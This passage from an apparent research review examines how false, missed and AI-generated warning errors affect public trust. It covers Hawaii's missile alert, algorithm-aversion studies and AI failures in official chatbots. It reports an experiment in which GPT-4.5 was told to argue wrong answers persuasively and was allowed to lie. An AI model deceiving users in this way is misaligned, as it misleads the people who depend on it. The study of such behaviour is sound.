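LeClerc's experiment allows a rough test of whether officials should warn less often to protect compliance. The program caught 16 of the 18 freezes at the 20% threshold and 12 at the 30% threshold. If these had been warnings to a town, and 60% of residents obeyed them at the 20% threshold, then 80% (60% × 16 ÷ 12) would have to obey at the 30% threshold to protect as many people.

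The false alarm ratio would fall by about four points, from 64% to 60%. By the larger of Trainor and colleagues' two estimates, the one for sheltering, that would raise compliance from 60% to about 65%. Even if the cry wolf effect were that strong, the town would be worse protected. The counts in this calculation come from an experiment about road salt, and the calculation leaves out the nights of needless evacuation that the town would avoid. The result could be different for another hazard. But a higher threshold has to raise compliance a lot to make up for the dangers it misses, and none of the tornado surveys suggests a gain of that size.

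### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

On 13 January 2018, during a tense period between the United States and North Korea, Hawaii's emergency management agency warned the whole state that a missile was coming.

- 8:05 a.m. A supervisor starts an unannounced drill by playing a recorded message over the phone to the officers on the day shift. The recording begins and ends with the word "exercise", but it also includes the sentence "This is not a drill".
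- 8:07. An officer who believes the attack is real selects the live alert and confirms it.
- 8:08. Phones across Hawaii show a warning of an incoming ballistic missile, with an instruction to seek shelter immediately.
- 8:10. The military confirms to the agency that nobody has launched a missile.
- 8:12. The agency cancels the alert. This stops further transmission, but people who have already received the warning see no correction.
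- About 8:20. Tulsi Gabbard, one of Hawaii's members of Congress, and then the agency post on social media that there is no threat.
- 8:24. The governor repeats the correction on Twitter.
- 8:45. The agency finally sends a correction to phones.

A badly scripted drill and one officer's misunderstanding caused the false alarm, with no AI involved, and the software let a single person send it. The agency knew the alarm was false within about three minutes, but it had no correction message ready, so the public waited another 35 minutes for one.

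Many people tried to check the alert before acting on it. Nautilus describes a survey by the disaster researcher Sarah DeYoung and four colleagues, in which residents recalled conferring with neighbours in driveways and searching online. Many noticed they could not hear air raid sirens. Some assumed the alert was a mistake, and others rang relatives to say goodbye. Afterwards, at least one respondent said he could never trust the agency again, while others said they would be better prepared for the next missile alert. The survey shows that people can respond to a false alarm in opposite ways, but such accounts cannot show whether residents across the state became less likely to take shelter.

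### Eight false alarms in Carnation

Repeated false alarms seem to have done more harm in Carnation, a Washington State town of about 2,000 people below a dam owned by the city of Seattle. In July 2020, sirens and a loudspeaker announced that the dam had failed and told everyone to leave. Residents packed the roads, believing a 30-foot wave was coming. The dam was intact, and a crew working on the warning system had set off the alarm by accident.

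The system gave seven more false alarms over the next four years. The mayor told Nautilus that each time he drove up to the evacuation site in the hills and waited, but nobody came. Collienne Becker, who had expected to drown in 2020, said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, though she knew waiting was probably a mistake. But the director of the senior centre said the alarms had left her staff better prepared.

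Carnation fits the cry wolf hypothesis better than the tornado surveys do. The errors were public, the same equipment caused several of them, and the danger never came, so residents never saw the sirens give a correct warning. However, the evidence comes from one town and a handful of interviews. Some residents may have stayed at home because they quickly learned that the alarm was false, not because they had stopped heeding the sirens.

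### An evacuation warning for ten million people

In January 2025, while several wildfires burned around Los Angeles, the county sent an evacuation warning meant for people near the Kenneth fire, on the county's western edge. The warning went to phones across the whole county, which has nearly ten million residents. A correction followed about 20 minutes later, but some phones kept receiving stray alerts into the next day. The cause was a technical failure, not an AI error. Staff had marked the right area on the map, but a later congressional inquiry concluded that the area had failed to save in the alerting system, probably because of a network fault, and that the software had not flagged the problem.

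Officials urged residents not to switch off emergency alerts on their phones. Americans can opt out of most of these alerts, and those who do may never learn of the next danger. Residents who doubt the county but still receive its alerts may at least look out of the window.

A late warning during the same fires was a much deadlier error. In western Altadena, evacuation orders came about nine hours after the Eaton fire started nearby, and nearly all of that fire's victims died there.

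### Warnings that came too late

On 29 October 2024, Spain's weather agency issued its highest warning for parts of Valencia soon after 7:30 a.m. The regional government sent no alert to phones until 8:11 p.m. By then water had filled streets and garages, and many of the victims were already dead or trapped. More than 220 people died. Eleven days later, about 130,000 people marched in Valencia city to demand that the regional president, Carlos Mazón, resign. He had spent much of the afternoon of the flood at a restaurant. He announced his resignation a year later.

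In Texas, the Guadalupe River rose by more than 20 feet before dawn on 4 July 2025, and floods in the region killed more than 130 people. The National Weather Service had sent a flash flood warning to phones at 1:14 a.m., hours before the worst of the flood. But many people were asleep or had no signal, Kerr County had no sirens along the river, and some residents received the county's own alerts only after the water arrived. Anyone who slept through the forecasters' warning was no better protected than if none had been sent.

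Human decisions and gaps in the systems for reaching people caused both disasters. AI played no known part in either failure.

No survey appears to have followed the same residents before and after the events in Hawaii, Los Angeles, Valencia or Texas, so we cannot rank them by measured loss of trust. The anger in Valencia was far greater and lasted far longer than in Hawaii, where the head of the agency resigned within weeks and the matter largely ended. But more than 220 people had died in Valencia, and many residents believed that their regional president had neglected his duty and then given shifting accounts of where he had been. That is an integrity failure as well as a late warning, and we cannot separate their effects. Protest marches are also weak evidence about compliance, since someone who has lost all faith in the regional government may still run upstairs at its next flood alert.

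An experiment in Britain supports that last possibility. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, gave participants 500 points in each of ten imaginary seasons and asked how much they would pay for protection against extreme weather. In the first nine seasons, one group saw accurate forecasts, a second saw false alarms nearly half the time, and a third saw forecasts that missed extreme weather about as often. In the tenth season, all three groups saw forecasts of the same quality.

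People who had seen many false alarms offered less for protection after a warning, a cry wolf effect. People who had often seen extreme weather arrive without a warning offered more, whether or not they received one. Yet more than four in five of the few warnings this second group were due to receive were false, a higher proportion than in the false alarm group. Losing points without warning seems to have affected them more than the false alarms did. Both effects were small compared with that of the forecast itself, since people in every group offered more when the stated chance of extreme weather was higher.

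### Which error costs the most compliance?

Repeated false alarms are the most likely of these errors to make people ignore the next warning. The British experiment shows this effect under controlled conditions, and the casualty records, the telephone interviews and Carnation also suggest it. *Weathering Climate Change* adds that farmers who met false alarms in an experimental game were then willing to pay less for a real forecast service, a small example of spillover. However, the southeastern surveys, which were larger than the telephone study, found no such effect. The effect is probably modest for ordinary weather warnings, but it may be much larger when one system repeatedly fails in public. A single false alarm that officials quickly correct probably has little effect, although Hawaii's was too unusual and too poorly measured to settle the question.

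A missed warning leads to more deaths than a false alarm, because people can't act on a warning they never receive. It is unclear whether it makes them more or less likely to comply with later warnings. Ripberger and colleagues found that missed tornadoes lowered people's trust, which in turn lowered their stated readiness to take shelter, whereas the participants in Britain became more cautious. Both could be true if people stop relying on the authority and start protecting themselves. That would help a family that can see the river rising, but it would be little use against a chemical leak or a virus, where people need the authority to tell them what to do.

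None of these studies tested a wrong instruction, which is perhaps the error that a faulty AI draft or translation is most likely to cause. Most false alarms waste an evening for the people who obey, but a wrong instruction may get them hurt, which would give their neighbours a much better reason to disobey next time.

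## Are mistakes by AI judged more harshly than mistakes by people?

People may react differently to a wrong evacuation route if a language model wrote it rather than a clerk, even though the harm is the same. In experiments, people have judged AI errors both more harshly and more leniently than human ones. The human failures described so far understate what an authority risks by using AI if people judge its errors more harshly, and overstate the risk if they are more lenient.

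Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who saw a forecasting algorithm make mistakes tended to abandon it, even when it was more accurate than the human alternative. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reviews this work and later experiments like it. People had no preference between a human adviser and an algorithm when they knew neither one's record. After bad advice, they abandoned the algorithm more readily than the person, unless the algorithm could learn.

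Other experiments suggested the opposite. Logg, Minson and Moore found in 2019 that people making numerical estimates preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi found in 2021 that people were more forgiving of a brand when an algorithm had caused harm than when a person had, because they held the algorithm less responsible.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Dietvorst's team measured whether people would rely on the algorithm again, while Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi measured how badly people thought of the brand. If a county chatbot sends someone to a locked shelter, that person may be less angry than if a careless clerk had made the mistake, but still never use the chatbot again. However, all these experiments were done before chatbots were in common use.

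### Attitudes to AI before it errs

People may judge AI errors harshly partly because they already disliked AI. Two meta-analyses from 2025, which pool the results of many experiments, estimate the size of this dislike. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found that consumers were averse to AI by 0.21 standard deviations on average. This gap is small. If we picked at random one person who had judged AI and one who had judged a human, the human would get the better rating about 56% of the time. Zehnle and colleagues add that the aversion depends heavily on context, is changing fast, and is often a product of how researchers study it.

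*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pooled more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants to try to explain when people prefer AI, according to MIT Sloan. People tended to prefer AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and the task did not have to be tailored to an individual, such as predicting a product's sales. This suggests that residents would accept an AI projection of flood depth fairly readily, but would want a person to advise them on moving a relative who depends on oxygen.

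### What the error adds

To test whether people judge AI errors more harshly, an experiment has to separate the effect of the error from the effect of the source. At a conference in July 2025, researchers described an experiment that would do this for a hurricane alert. Its 420 participants, from a densely populated, disaster-prone community, would browse a simulated social media feed containing a post that orders an evacuation and names a shelter. Some would see a post from an AI source and others one from a human. For half of each group, the post would give an address and route that local people would easily recognise as wrong. Participants would then rate how much they trust the message and how likely they are to follow it.

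The extra penalty for AI would be the fall in trust in the AI alert minus the fall in trust in the human one, the same subtraction as in the study of vaccination in Pakistan. If the error cut trust by 1.5 points for the AI alert and by 1 point for the human one, the penalty would be half a point, however much trust in the two alerts differed before the error.

The researchers predicted that people would initially find the AI alert less credible, and that a mistake would lower trust in it more sharply. No results appear to have been published. With about 105 people in each of the four groups, the experiment would have a good chance of detecting an extra penalty only if that penalty were about half a standard deviation or more. It could easily miss a penalty as small as the average aversion Zehnle and colleagues found. It would also measure what people say they intend to do rather than what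 they do.

Evidence from outside emergencies suggests that people judge mistakes by AI more harshly than mistakes by people. *Public Opinion on Government Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Coloumbe, 2026) describes an experiment in which 8,000 people in Canada judged public services after an error by either public servants or AI. They reacted strongly against AI errors, though the paper does not give the size of the effect. False positives (finding something that was not there) and false negatives (missing something that was) made no difference to the reaction. This may not hold for warnings, since a missed flood can kill people and a false alarm usually does not.

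*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study of language models, comes closer to repeating the 2015 finding. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant. The researchers did not tell them which, but 94% of those who had GPT-5 guessed that it was an AI. After each conversation, participants could change their answer and then saw the correct one. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer either every time or half the time. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

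| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Participants persuaded by AI in the fifth | Participants persuaded by a human in the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 90% | 51% |
| Right half the time | 55% | 45% |

A record of errors reduced the AI's persuasiveness by 35 percentage points and the human's by only 6, a statistically significant difference. This resembles algorithm aversion, but the AI started from a much higher level. It lost most of its advantage, yet was still at least as persuasive as a human with the same poor record. Jones and colleagues also point out that the human advisers often explained correct answers badly, so even those with a perfect record may have had little trust to lose.

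People may also be harsher on AI because they expect more of it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) suggests that people may be averse to algorithms because they want perfect predictions and have little tolerance for mistakes. The kind of mistake matters too. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) summarises laboratory experiments in which people assumed that what is hard for humans is also hard for AI. When an AI failed at something humans find easy, they concluded too readily that it was bad at everything.

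The earlier argument that a wrong shelter address is strong evidence of a careless office holds for people, since anyone who gets an easy task wrong probably does harder ones badly too. But a language model can summarise a long flood plan well and still give the wrong street number. Residents who see the wrong number may reject the summary as well, although the error is weaker evidence of a bad summary than it would be if a person had written both.

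### One algorithm fails and people doubt the others

In 13 studies with 3,724 participants in total, Longoni and colleagues examined what people conclude about other AI systems after one fails. In a typical study, participants read about a government service that had made serious errors. Half read that an algorithm was responsible and half that a person was, but the text was otherwise the same. They then rated, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely), how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to get the same kind of work wrong at a different agency.

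| Work that went wrong | Expected error by another algorithm | Expected error by another person |
|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Social security benefits | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Checks for unemployment fraud | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits | 5.44 | 4.77 |
| Consumer complaints | 5.32 | 4.40 |
| Benefits for poor families | 5.24 | 4.24 |
| Monitoring of child abuse | 5.42 | 4.45 |

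The gap was always between half a point and one point, or between a third of a standard deviation and a full one. Longoni and colleagues use the term "algorithmic transference" for this tendency to generalise more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's. It is a form of spillover, as when the Filipino parents lost confidence in vaccines that had nothing wrong with them.

The researchers' explanation is that people tend to see members of groups they don't belong to as all alike, and participants saw algorithms this way. In the study of unemployment benefits, participants rated the similarity of algorithms doing such work at 5.60 out of 7, and the similarity of people doing it at 4.46. In another study, the researchers told some participants that different contractors had built the states' algorithms and that the algorithms had little in common. Those participants rated the expected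 error by another algorithm at 4.64, compared with 5.28 among participants who weren't told this. The lower rating was close to the 4.45 for a person.

Knowing more about AI did not make people generalise less. The fraud study used people who worked or had trained in technology, and they generalised in the same way. In the study of unemployment benefits, scores on a 16-question test about AI made no difference. But people uncomfortable with new technology generalised more, and those comfortable with it showed no clear sign of generalising.

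Longoni and colleagues consider it largely unwarranted to generalise from one agency's AI failure to another agency's AI, because agencies buy their systems from different suppliers or build their own. That is less true of chatbots and drafting tools, many of which run on models from a handful of companies. Most of the Ohio health districts that had adopted AI relied on free tools, and if two districts use the same tool, an error in one is good evidence about how reliable the tool is in the other.

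The studies have two weaknesses as evidence about a single error. Most described a widespread failure, such as a review finding that most of an algorithm's calculations were wrong. The disability study came closest to a single case, telling the story of one woman whose care hours the state had cut. The studies also had no comparison group that read about no failure, so people might have expected more errors from algorithms anyway. However, the result with different contractors suggests that a general dislike of algorithms does not fully explain the findings.

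Human oversight also removed the effect. After an algorithm failed in Michigan, participants rated the likely error of another algorithm in Ohio at 5.39 if it worked alone, but at 4.30 if it assisted a person who made the final decision. That is encouraging for alerts, which a person normally approves. But the algorithm that failed had no supervisor, so the experiment did not test how people react when oversight itself fails, as it would if officials approved a bad AI draft.

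### Does the loss reach the institution?

An authority can survive a loss of public trust in its chatbot more easily than a loss of trust in itself. Longoni and colleagues found signs that the damage from an algorithm's failure goes beyond the tool. Some people read about an algorithm's failure and then rated how likely they were to apply for benefits from an agency that used an algorithm. Others read about a person's failure and did the same for an agency that used a person. The first group was less willing to apply. On a scale where 7 meant unlikely to apply, the first group averaged 3.15 for disability benefits and 3.97 for family benefits, compared with 2.63 and 2.93 for the second.

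The gap was larger for trust in the agency. Participants read that either an algorithm or a person had failed at monitoring child abuse for the police in one county. They rated how much they would trust police in Rhode Island who used the same kind of decision-maker. Trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 after the algorithm's failure and 4.02 after the person's.

Many people would probably distrust a police force that let an algorithm monitor child abuse even if they had never heard of a failure, so this result may overstate the damage to an institution that had done nothing wrong. The data on applying for services support this interpretation, because the expectation of further errors accounts for only 24 to 30% of the gap in willingness to apply. Most of the gap came from something else, possibly a preference for dealing with a person. The question about Rhode Island also assumed that the police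 were using an algorithm, and trust might be much higher in a force that had stopped using one.

None of these studies measured trust in the agency that had made the error. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi came closer, finding that people thought less badly of an organisation when an algorithm was at fault than when a person was. But they studied customers of a brand, and residents in an emergency may react differently. Someone who relied on the county for an evacuation route may see the decision to let AI write it as the real mistake, and blame the officials who made that decision.

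Whom people blame also affects how far the damage spreads. In a further study of unemployment benefits, Longoni and colleagues attributed the same failure to an algorithm, a person or a brand, and asked participants how much error they expected from another of the same kind. Expected error was 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. News that a county's AI sent residents to the wrong shelter may therefore harm trust in other counties' AI tools more than news that the county itself did. The study did not measure whether the county would suffer less if its AI were blamed.

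### Labelling a message as AI-written

People cannot hold an error against AI unless they know AI was involved. In most experiments, labels disclosing this lower trust even when the message is correct.

Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, in *AI talking science*, showed 1,059 people in Germany an exchange about nanoparticles in sunscreen. The answers came either from a chatbot or from a human scientist, and their content was the same. The researchers expected people to trust the chatbot more because it would seem more objective. Instead, participants rated the scientist as more objective and more trustworthy, at 5.64 out of 7 compared with 5.11 for the chatbot. Both scores were well above the midpoint, however, and the topic carried little risk. Greussing and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of messages about vaccination, in which people rated arguments with an AI label as lower in quality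 than arguments with a human label or no label. (Their test of a disclaimer belongs with the safeguards.)

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 142 people health information written by either a human professional or a language model, and labelled some of each with the wrong author. Participants trusted the language model's text more than the professional's, but they trusted text labelled as human more than text labelled as AI, whoever had written it. A health department might therefore produce a more trusted leaflet by using AI, but lose some of that trust if it disclosed that it had done so.

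Labelling a message as AI-written can also harm the organisation's reputation. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence loses out to humans in credibility during corporate crisis responses* describes an experiment with press releases from a company in a crisis. When people thought AI had written the release, they rated its credibility at 4.38 out of 7, compared with 4.82 for a human author, and the company's reputation at 4.49, compared with 4.84. The drop in reputation is modest, but it occurred without any factual error. It may partly reflect a feeling that a company in trouble should speak for itself.

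In the surveys in Britain and the United States, however, Cheng reports that trust rose when a crisis message clearly disclosed that AI had helped to create it, especially if the message also mentioned human oversight. The apparent conflict may arise because Greussing and colleagues compared a chatbot with a scientist, whereas Cheng describes the effect of making AI involvement clear. An authority that uses AI cannot honestly claim a human author, so it must choose between a clear label, a vague one and none. The vaccination study did compare AI labels with no label and found that the labels lowered ratings of the arguments' quality, but it did not measure trust in whoever published them. Cheng gives no effect sizes, so we cannot tell whether the gain from openness would offset such a loss.

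For disaster warnings, the authority behind a message may matter more than the technology. *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports two online experiments with 599 people in China. Participants trusted government warnings more than AI warnings, and trusted them most when the two agreed. When the two conflicted, participants tended to follow whichever warned of greater danger, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it. If residents elsewhere do the same, an AI summary that understates a storm will do limited harm to those who also see the official warning, but one that overstates it could lead people to evacuate against official advice.

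Some researchers are more optimistic about AI as a messenger. A University of Texas team that is building a multilingual emergency chatbot with the city of Austin suggests that residents might trust the chatbot more than a human, according to Texas Connect's *AI to the rescue?* (2025). That is plausible for someone who reads little English and would otherwise wait for an interpreter.

### An assistant that is always wrong

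Low trust is one danger, but people may also keep following an AI system that repeatedly misleads them. Jones and colleagues found that this happened when nobody told people the correct answers.

In an experiment with 420 students, each student's fifth conversation with GPT-4.5 was about a question they had answered correctly and with great confidence. GPT-4.5 always argued for the wrong answer. Some students had seen the correct answer after each earlier conversation, and others had not.

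| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | Persuaded, with correct answers shown | Persuaded, without them |
|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 67% | 38% |
| Wrong every time | 21% | 48% |

Students who saw the correct answers relied much less on the assistant that had been wrong. Those who did not see the answers were at least as likely to follow the assistant that had been wrong four times as the one that had been right four times (the difference between 38% and 48% could be chance). In an earlier experiment with questions that students were unsure about, the two assistants persuaded 89% and 90% of those who did not see the answers.

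Many students resisted false claims as they came up. Among those who received no feedback and disagreed with the assistant in the first four conversations, it persuaded 81% when it argued for the truth but only 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Resisting these claims did not make students more cautious in the last conversation. In the earlier experiment, students followed the assistant that was always wrong just as readily, although they said afterwards that it had been incorrect more often.

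People also found it hard to tell error from deceit. In a version with feedback, participants who had met the assistant that was always wrong rated accidental mistakes 5.7 out of 7 as an explanation for its wrong answers, and deliberate deception 5.9. The researchers had told the assistant to mislead participants. But if people are this unsure about the cause, some will suspect dishonesty when an official chatbot makes an honest mistake, and dishonesty is harder to forgive than error.

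These results probably overstate the danger from an ordinary chatbot. The researchers told the models to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to lie, whereas a health department's chatbot has no such instruction. The students had nothing at stake and could not look anything up. Someone deciding whether to drive through floodwater might check more carefully, or have no time to check.

A single line stating the assistant's answer persuaded 17% of the students overall, while a conversation persuaded 42%. A phone alert resembles the single line, and an official chatbot resembles the conversation. A false answer from a chatbot may therefore be harder to resist than the same answer in an alert, because the chatbot can respond to a resident's doubts with more false reasons.

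### How overreliance and a collapse of trust can follow one error

Whether people trust an AI system too much or too little after an error depends largely on whether they learn of it. Suppose a health department's chatbot tells 400 people to isolate for five days when the rule is ten. Most will never find out, so they will go back to work while still infectious and have no reason to stop using the chatbot. Then a local newspaper prints one of the answers, and 50,000 readers who have never used the chatbot learn that it gave dangerous advice. Some may then doubt other departments' AI tools too.

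Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues who saw the correct answers knew when the assistant had been right and when it had been wrong. Newspaper readers hear mainly about the errors, since a correct answer about isolation is not news. Readers may therefore trust the chatbot less than its record warrants, while the 400 people it misled still trust it too much.

People discover errors faster in some emergencies than in others. A family that drives to a closed shelter learns of the mistake on arrival and can warn the neighbours, so trust in that source may fall within the hour. People may never discover that advice about a vaccine or an infection was wrong, because those who fall ill have many possible explanations for it. Overreliance is therefore more likely in a long epidemic. A sudden loss of trust is more likely during a storm or a fire, when many people receive the same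 wrong instruction and discover the error at about the same time.

An authority can easily mistake overreliance on a chatbot for success. Steady use and few complaints are weak evidence that its answers are right, because students who received no feedback kept following an assistant that had been wrong every time.

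## What errors has AI already made in official and emergency information?

AI has already put false statements into official weather graphics, government chatbots and search results. Journalists found most of these errors and reported what went wrong and how officials responded. Nobody appears to have measured trust or behaviour before and after any of them, and nobody has shown that one made people less willing to follow official advice. Real errors are harder to study than invented ones, which researchers usually use so they can measure trust before and after the error.

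### Weather graphics

In early January 2026, the Missoula, Montana, office of the US National Weather Service posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie, Idaho, on a map that included two towns that don't exist. It gave "Orangeotild" a 10% chance of high winds and showed weaker gusts just to the south in "Whata Bod". Staff had used generative AI to draw the base map, and several other names on it were wrong. According to Mellen's *‘Whata Bod’: An AI-generated NWS map invented fake towns in Idaho*, the post went up on a Saturday and came down on the Monday, the day the Washington Post asked about it. A spokeswoman said the office had "quickly corrected" the map. The replacement also looked AI-generated but had fewer errors, according to Gizmodo's *NWS AI-Generated Weather Predictions Are Making Up New Towns*.

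Nothing suggests that the wind forecast itself was wrong, and the expected winds were mild. But people use town names to find where they are on a weather map. If the map had shown a flash flood warning, residents who could not find their town might have thought the warning was for somewhere else.

The Missoula map may not have been the first of its kind. In November 2025 the Rapid City, South Dakota, office posted a forecast graphic with misspelled place names and the logo of Gemini, Google's AI model. The Weather Service did not confirm that AI had made it. The agency told Mellen that using AI in material for the public is uncommon but not prohibited.

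In October 2026, Hurricane Isaias struck the Gulf Coast as a Category 3 storm, and an emergency manager in Alabama published a graphic of where a "sting jet" of high winds might hit the coast. He had asked a chatbot to make it because he wanted people in his county to focus on the danger. Laura Myers, who directs the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety, told Bittle that the graphic achieved this but was not meteorologically accurate. She knew about it only because a meteorologist had spotted the mistake and phoned her. Nine months before the incident, Chris Gloninger, a former television meteorologist, had told Mellen he did not think forecasters would use generative AI for an event that threatened public safety.

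The hurricane graphic was probably more dangerous than the map but less damaging to trust. Anyone who lives near Camas Prairie can see that "Whata Bod" is a nonsense name, so the map embarrassed the agency without misleading many people. Residents who relied on the hurricane graphic probably could not tell that it was inaccurate, so they had no reason to think less of the county unless the actual winds later differed from those shown.

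Gloninger worried that invented towns would damage public trust in the Weather Service. Claire Wardle, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, worried that people might come to distrust quite different kinds of AI, such as the models that improve the forecasts. Longoni and colleagues found this kind of spillover in their experiments. These were predictions, but *AI-Generated Weather Maps Invent Fake Idaho Towns, Raising Trust Concerns* (2026), a later entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, states as fact that the map "eroded trust". The entry's summary is labelled as AI-written, and no survey appears to support the claim.

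### The World Health Organization's SARAH

On 2 April 2024 the WHO introduced SARAH, a chatbot with an animated human face that answered health questions in eight languages. It covered everyday subjects such as tobacco, healthy eating and mental health. The WHO was also asking researchers and governments how it might use the chatbot in health emergencies.

Reporters found errors in SARAH, the WHO's health chatbot, within weeks of its launch. It ran on an OpenAI model whose training data ended in September 2021. *WHO unveiled a new AI-powered chatbot to provide basic health information* (Nix, 2024) reports that SARAH described the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab as still in clinical trials, although American regulators had approved it in January 2023. When asked whether hepatitis deaths were rising, it gave details from the WHO's recent report only after the questioner told it to check the agency's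 website. It could not name anywhere to get a mammogram in Washington, DC. Politico's reporters tested it for hours and found that it often contradicted itself when they repeated a question, according to the AI Incident Database's copy of their article, *The WHO's broken bot* (2024).

These are mostly cases of outdated advice and missing answers, and the WHO had warned on its website that responses "may not always be accurate". The underlying model is also several generations old, and a current chatbot that searches the web would be much less likely to miss a drug approval from the year before. The contradictions are more worrying in an emergency, because two members of one family could ask the same question and get different instructions.

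The ethicists Federico Germani, Giovanni Spitale and Nikola Biller-Andorno argue that SARAH could unintentionally lower public trust. The University of Zurich's *New study highlights ethical challenges in AI-driven public health communication* summarises their reasons, which include unclear accountability and the loss of human contact. This ethical argument would apply to some extent even if all of SARAH's answers were correct.

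### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City's chatbot is the clearest case of an authority keeping a faulty AI system running after the public had learned of its errors, although it had nothing to do with emergencies. The city launched it in October 2023 to help business owners with regulations, and promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 official web pages.

In March 2024 two news organisations, The Markup and THE CITY, reported that New York City's MyCity chatbot was telling businesses that illegal practices were allowed. It said that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. The law allowed landlords to refuse vouchers only in rare cases.

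That same month Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, had told a panel that trust was the most important thing when governments use AI. He mentioned an Air Canada chatbot that had misinformed a customer about refunds, and said government should not "lose that kind of trust even one time". The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) quotes him from a recording.

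The city left the chatbot online. Mayor Eric Adams admitted that its answers were "wrong in some areas" and promised to fix them, according to Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). Officials added a more prominent notice telling visitors not to treat the responses as legal or professional advice. When a reporter then asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes. When a tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if a landlord failed to make repairs, it simply said no. Reporters who asked the same question twice got two very different replies.

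Officials later improved some answers and narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would accept, but it stayed up for another 22 months. In January 2026 the next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and said that cutting the chatbot, which cost about half a million dollars, could save money. The city had taken it down by 4 February. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a member of the mayor's transition team had seen the original articles and suggested the cut. The errors therefore helped to end the chatbot, but only after an election and during a budget crisis.

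No one properly tested Kim's fear that one failure could cost the government the public's trust. The city could have compared how many business owners used the chatbot before and after March 2024, but it does not appear to have published those figures. They would have been hard to interpret anyway, because many readers tried the chatbot after the report just to see what it would get wrong.

### America.gov and the question of independence

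President Trump launched America.gov on 29 September 2026 as a single place to ask about any federal service. Its chatbot runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. The White House promised answers "only from official government sources".

On the first day, the chatbot contradicted the president on several subjects. It said that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election and that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii. The next morning it refused some of the same questions. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that when Lotz asked about the election at around 9:15 a.m., the reply was that the service did not provide "political commentary". A colleague in Arkansas who asked that morning got the answer that Biden had won. By the time the article appeared that afternoon, Lotz was again getting answers like those of the first day.

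Although a refusal is not a factual error, the case matters because people may suspect that the answers depend on what suits the president, and so doubt the government's honesty more than its competence. In *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, the journalist Judd Legum (2026) wrote that the chatbot "was censored" within hours of its launch. The White House said that America.gov "will continue to be updated" to give Americans the most accurate and reliable federal information, which neither confirms nor denies a change to the political answers.

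There are innocent explanations. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel office, told Lotz that a model may by chance answer a question one time and refuse it the next if the question is on the border of what it treats as political. Gemini and Grok may also treat such questions differently, and the site may reuse a stored answer for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an organisation that evaluates AI, agreed that chance could be the cause but said that the system's restrictions might also be steering its answers towards what the president or his party wants.

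Different users got different answers on the same morning, and the original answers came back, which fits Nesting's account. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) also reports that on 30 September the chatbot still rejected the president's claim that inflation under Biden had been the worst ever. But the refusals appeared just after Democratic politicians had begun sharing the embarrassing answers. The refusals used similar wording, which suggests a rule against political commentary, though that rule could have existed from the start. Only the people who run the site can know, so a resident who suspects interference cannot rule it out, and may remember the suspicion when the same site gives advice about an epidemic.

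In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, written for CBS News, Gounder (2026) asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and found both right and wrong answers. The health answers cite agencies under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines. On the day the chatbot launched, he said AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country".

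A chatbot that draws only on official pages will repeat any mistakes they contain, so it can mislead readers even when it reports its sources accurately. Readers may also judge its answers by their opinion of the source. People who distrust Kennedy may reject a correct answer about measles because his department supplied it, while his admirers may accept a wrong one, as the surveys about nuclear power and genetically modified food would suggest.

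### Messages from private companies

Authorities also have to deal with AI errors that they did not make. In July 2026 an AI-generated crime alert reported an officer shooting in Waco, Texas, but the event was a police training exercise. *Waco police warn residents about AI-generated crime alerts* (Leh, 2026) reports that the department asked residents to verify such alerts. The software had made much the same mistake as the officer in Hawaii who took a drill for a missile attack. But the police had not sent the Waco alert, so they could only contradict it and hope that its readers saw the correction.

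An error like this could reduce residents' trust in the app but not in the police. It could also make them slower to react to a real police alert if they do not look closely at who sent it. The Waco case gives no evidence either way.

A more serious error occurred during the Pacific tsunami alerts of 29 July 2025. According to news reports at the time, the chatbot Grok told some users of the social network X that the tsunami warning for Hawaii had been cancelled while it was still in force. A false all-clear has the same effect as a missed warning on anyone who believes it. The waves that reached Hawaii did little damage, but larger ones could have harmed people who went back to the shore too early. Grok's error was apparently unintentional, but the alerts also prompted fakes. *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (Beaty, 2025) describes AI-generated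 videos of enormous waves that drew millions of views before fact-checkers could respond.

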